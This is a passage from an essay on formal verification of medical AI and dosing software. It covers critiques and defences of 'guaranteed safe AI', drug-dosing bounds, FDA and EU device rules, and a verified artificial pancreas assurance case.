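| Specification | 0: none | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts | 3: a hand-written limit |
| Verifier | 0: no guarantee | 10: a proof short enough for people to read | 9: a formal proof |

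A strong verifier does not raise the other two grades. The sepsis policy also had an exact verifier, but its world model came from counting what happened to past patients. Nobody had audited whether the model correctly described cause and effect, so it belongs nearer level 1, a trained simulator.

Medicine is one of the paper's least developed examples. The proposed system diagnoses disease and gives medical advice. Its specification requires "precise and effective treatment recommendations", and its world model covers the human body and environmental factors.

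### Can anyone model a body well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its software was free of certain internal faults but had proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so about 40% of missions would still fail with perfect software.

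He considers biology much harder. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measurement is also difficult. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposals ask for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

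These comparisons set too high a standard for many treatment decisions. The vancomycin model has three constants and doesn't represent cells, and a doctor can check its main prediction with a blood test. A reader commenting on Dickson's essay makes the same point about viruses. The original proposals included machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, which is a much narrower task than predicting the effects of any DNA sequence on a body.

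Ammann, who also signed the position paper, gives the fullest reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The model doesn't need complete measurements either, because it can allow for every value an unmeasured quantity might take. This is the reason for running the vancomycin check with the lowest plausible elimination rate, in case the kidneys fail.

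Dickson also claims that the proposals promise failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification itself can include probabilities, so a guarantee might be that harm occurs in at most 1% of cases. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for including doubts about the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

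(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee for a ten-day course of vancomycin, which has 20 dosing decisions, is 0.999²⁰, or 98%. An insulin controller makes 288 decisions a day, so its guarantee falls to 75% after one day. To keep it at 99% for a year, ε would have to be about one in ten million. In the man who used GlucOS, glucose departed from the expected change 9% of the time. That isn't a value for ε, because the departures came in clusters and didn't necessarily take his glucose out of range, but it gives little reason to expect an ε as low as one in ten million. Only data from patients can supply ε, so even a guarantee that allows for an imperfect model depends on clinical evidence.

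Dalrymple and colleagues give two further answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. This doesn't carry over to medicine, because a dosing program can kill a patient without having any model of the body. The second is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but some assumptions are easier to defend than others. Relying on a trial means assuming that future patients will resemble those who took part, which is usually easier to defend than a set of equations for sepsis.

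### Caution in one direction

A conservative model works well when harm lies in only one direction, but clinicians usually have to avoid harm in two, because too little of a drug can be as dangerous as too much.

Suppose a first dose of D milligrams, given quickly into a vein, has to bring the concentration to between 10 and 20 mg/L. The dose raises the concentration by D/V, where V is the volume of distribution. The hospital knows only that V lies between 25 and 70 liters. To stay within the upper limit even if the volume is 25 liters, the dose must satisfy

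D ≤ 20 × 25 = 500

To reach the lower limit even if the volume is 70 liters, it must satisfy

D ≥ 10 × 70 = 700

No dose meets both requirements, so a solver would return "unsatisfiable". In this example, a dose that is provably right for everyone exists only if the largest possible volume is at most twice the smallest. If measurements narrowed the range to between 40 and 60 liters, any dose from 600 to 800 mg would work.

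Ammann recognizes this drawback in her own example. Her check would block a virus if any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This avoids simulating a body, but she notes that it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. Blocking a DNA order mainly delays a laboratory, and she suggests further steps to recover the useful sequences, but a patient with a severe infection may not be able to wait.

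She also limits the approach to subjects that science understands well and that don't depend heavily on individual behavior, and she doesn't consider it promising for chatbots. These limits exclude most of the language-model advice in the previous sections. They also make insulin delivery a difficult case, since glucose depends on when a person decides to eat or exercise.

One comment on Ammann's reply calls it laughable to claim that models can be both conservative and informative. This objection is too broad, because an upper limit on a drug level is informative, though whether the model behind it is conservative depends on the drug and the patient. The comment also says that nobody who believed in a guarantee would bother to monitor the system. That seems mistaken, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and the monitor checks whether they still hold, as GlucOS does when it stops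 insulin because glucose is falling too fast.

For treatment, then, Ammann's reply seems to succeed for a fairly small group of requirements. These set an upper or lower limit on a quantity that a hospital can measure, in cases where simple equations describe the body well. For broader claims, such as that a treatment will do more good than harm, Dickson's objection still holds. His point that a proof may describe a different machine from the one in use also applies to treatment. Vehicle's digital fingerprint ties a proof to one network file, but it can't detect a faulty pump.

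### Questions that need other evidence

A dosing system can satisfy every theorem about it while the questions in this table remain open.

| Question | What the proof takes for granted | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the treatment help? | Meeting the target, such as a drug level, improves health | A randomized trial that measures health |
| Are the inputs true? | The record or sensor matches the patient | Comparison with the original notes, a repeat test or the patient's own account |
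| Does the specification weigh harms as the patient would? | One ranking of harms suits everyone | Research on patients' preferences, and a conversation with this patient |
| Do clinicians follow the advice? | Every recommendation becomes a treatment | Observation in ordinary care |

The question about harms is easy to overlook because a specification looks like a technical document. Suppose a drug lowers a patient's yearly risk of stroke from 3% to 2% and raises the risk of serious bleeding from 1% to 3%. If the patient considers a stroke w times as bad as a bleed, the drug is worth taking when

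w × 1 > 2

Whether a patient should take a drug that prevents strokes but can cause bleeding depends partly on how they weigh the two harms. The drug may be right for someone who dreads a stroke three times as much as a bleed, even if it isn't for someone who considers them equally bad. If its bleeding risk is above 2%, a specification that keeps that risk below 2% would rule it out for both. Software could be proven to meet this specification and still give the first patient the wrong treatment by their own standards. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set its risk criteria by collective deliberation. That suits a shared danger such as an engineered virus better than a treatment choice that mainly affects one person.

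A study in Nairobi illustrates the evidence needed on benefit and use. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda Health clinics. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool based on an OpenAI language model that reviewed their decisions during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. Others worked without it. Independent physicians rated visits for errors and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

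These are good results for a tool with no formal proof behind it, although OpenAI staff took part in the research. Penda had to actively encourage clinicians to use the tool, so the software alone might have achieved less. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they said they felt afterward. Fewer errors probably lead to better health eventually, but this study didn't demonstrate that, and a verified rule layer would also need to be tested for its effect on patients' health.

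### What US and EU rules ask for

In the United States, the first issue is whether software counts as a medical device at all. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated January 29 that replaced a version issued on January 6. The guidance isn't legally binding, but the law behind it is. Software is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

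1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns from sensors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to health professionals or supports their decisions.
4. It lets those professionals review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

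None of the criteria asks for a formal proof, and a proof wouldn't change how they apply to the systems described earlier.

| System | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin controller | Device | The FDA counts repeated readings from a glucose sensor as a pattern |
| Model that writes X-ray reports | Device | It analyzes medical images |
| Chatbot that advises patients | Not covered by this exemption | Its users are not health professionals |
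| Drug-conflict rules shown to a doctor | Possibly exempt | The doctor can read the rule and check the record |

The sepsis policy is harder to classify. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, the revised guidance covers time-critical decisions under the fourth criterion. This makes sense because a doctor with minutes to act can hardly review the reasoning behind a policy with 25 possible actions. The policy's survival probability of 87.51% wouldn't help, because it is an average over all patients in the model and doesn't explain why this patient should get a particular treatment.

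Under the fourth criterion, some kinds of formal evidence are also more useful than others. The law firm Frier Levitt lists what the FDA recommends that developers disclose, including the intended patients, the inputs, and a plain-language account of how the algorithm works and how they validated it. Developers could include a proof in the account of validation. But Marabou's record of why a network never exceeds a limit would not help a doctor who wants to know why the network recommended 500 mg. A derivation like VERDICT's, which lists the facts and assumptions behind a single decision, comes much closer to what the criterion requires.

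The January revision was part of a wider loosening of the rules. Covington reports that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought it imposed conditions that the law didn't require. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the FDA's commissioner presented the changes as promoting innovation in AI, although the January 6 text doesn't specifically mention AI. The next day, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin reports in *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

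The FDA nevertheless says it intends to be consistent with a document on the same subject from an international forum of medical-device regulators. The document divides the evidence for software into three parts. Developers should show that the software's output has an established link to the medical condition, that the software computes the output correctly, and that using the output achieves its purpose in the intended patients. A formal proof can contribute to the second part.

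In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI software that counts as a medical device. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its data, report how well the model performs in different groups of patients, and explain how they will monitor it in use. These are mostly requests for measurements, which a proof could supplement but not replace.

The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation classifies software that informs treatment decisions by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Such software is at least class IIa, the second-lowest main risk class, and belongs to the highest class if the harm could be death. Manufacturers must carry out a clinical evaluation and develop the software according to the state of the art, including "verification and validation". That phrase covers testing and review as well as proof, so a manufacturer could submit a proof but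 doesn't need one.

For AI devices that an outside body must assess, the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties that include risk management, suitable data, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. Manufacturers must test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance. Proving an upper limit on a dose could help show robustness, but manufacturers would still have to test the system.

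### An assurance case for an artificial pancreas

Regulators need a way to judge a proof alongside tests, trials and expert opinion. They can use an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a broad claim, such as that a device is safe, into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that the FDA's guidance on infusion pumps suggests including an assurance case in an application.

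They built one for an artificial pancreas, another name for an automated insulin system, in which a neural network predicts glucose and a separate algorithm sets the dose. In simplified form, the argument runs:

- The controller is safe and effective.
  - If the glucose predictions are accurate, the dosing algorithm is safe and effective.
  - The prediction network is safe and effective.
    - The team developed the network properly.
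      - The network meets its formal requirements.
      - The formal requirements match the clinical ones.
    - The network works safely as part of the whole system.

Formal verification supports only one of these claims, that the network meets its formal requirements. The team left the claims about the dosing algorithm and the whole system for others to support. A separate branch of the argument covers the quality of the training data.

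The data came from a simulator. The team removed ten of the 30 virtual patients because their records included negative glucose values, then trained a small network on the rest to predict glucose over the next 30 minutes. The network passed the accuracy test, with a typical error of 3 mg/dL against a limit of 12. But 99.75% of the data were in the normal range and only 0.11%, about 250 of 230,000 readings, were low, so the network could predict dangerous lows badly and still pass.

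Bagheri and colleagues then used a network verifier to check properties based on how the body works, such as a limit on how fast predicted glucose can change. Every property failed at first, so they narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some held. One of these was that glucose would exceed 200 mg/dL half an hour after a certain meal. It held when all the readings from the past hour were exactly 180 mg/dL, but failed when they could be anywhere from 180 to 183. Few patients have 12 identical readings in a row, so the proof applies to almost none of them.

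A larger network satisfied the wider version but violated a property that the small one had met. Its first two layers had 128 and 64 units, like those of the vancomycin network, but it had 36 inputs instead of five. One of its checks took 16 days. Repeating such a check for each patient or each retrained network would be impractical.

Not all of the failed checks point to faults in the network. One clinical requirement is that insulin takes time to lower glucose. The printed formula for it requires that, after a large enough dose, the first five glucose predictions all lie outside the normal range and the sixth inside it. A patient who starts at 120 mg/dL and stays in range would violate this, so an accurate network would fail the check. The same formula is printed for a different requirement, about when insulin in the blood peaks, although the network doesn't predict insulin.

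In the assurance case, this problem belongs under the claim that the formal requirements match the clinical ones. Bagheri and colleagues consider that claim justified because there is "an exact mapping" between the two lists. The mapping pairs each clinical requirement they had data for with a formula, but it doesn't show that the formula means the same thing as the requirement. A diabetes specialist who worked through the formula with a few example patients would probably have found the mistake, and a regulator could reasonably ask for a record of such a review before looking at the verifier's results.
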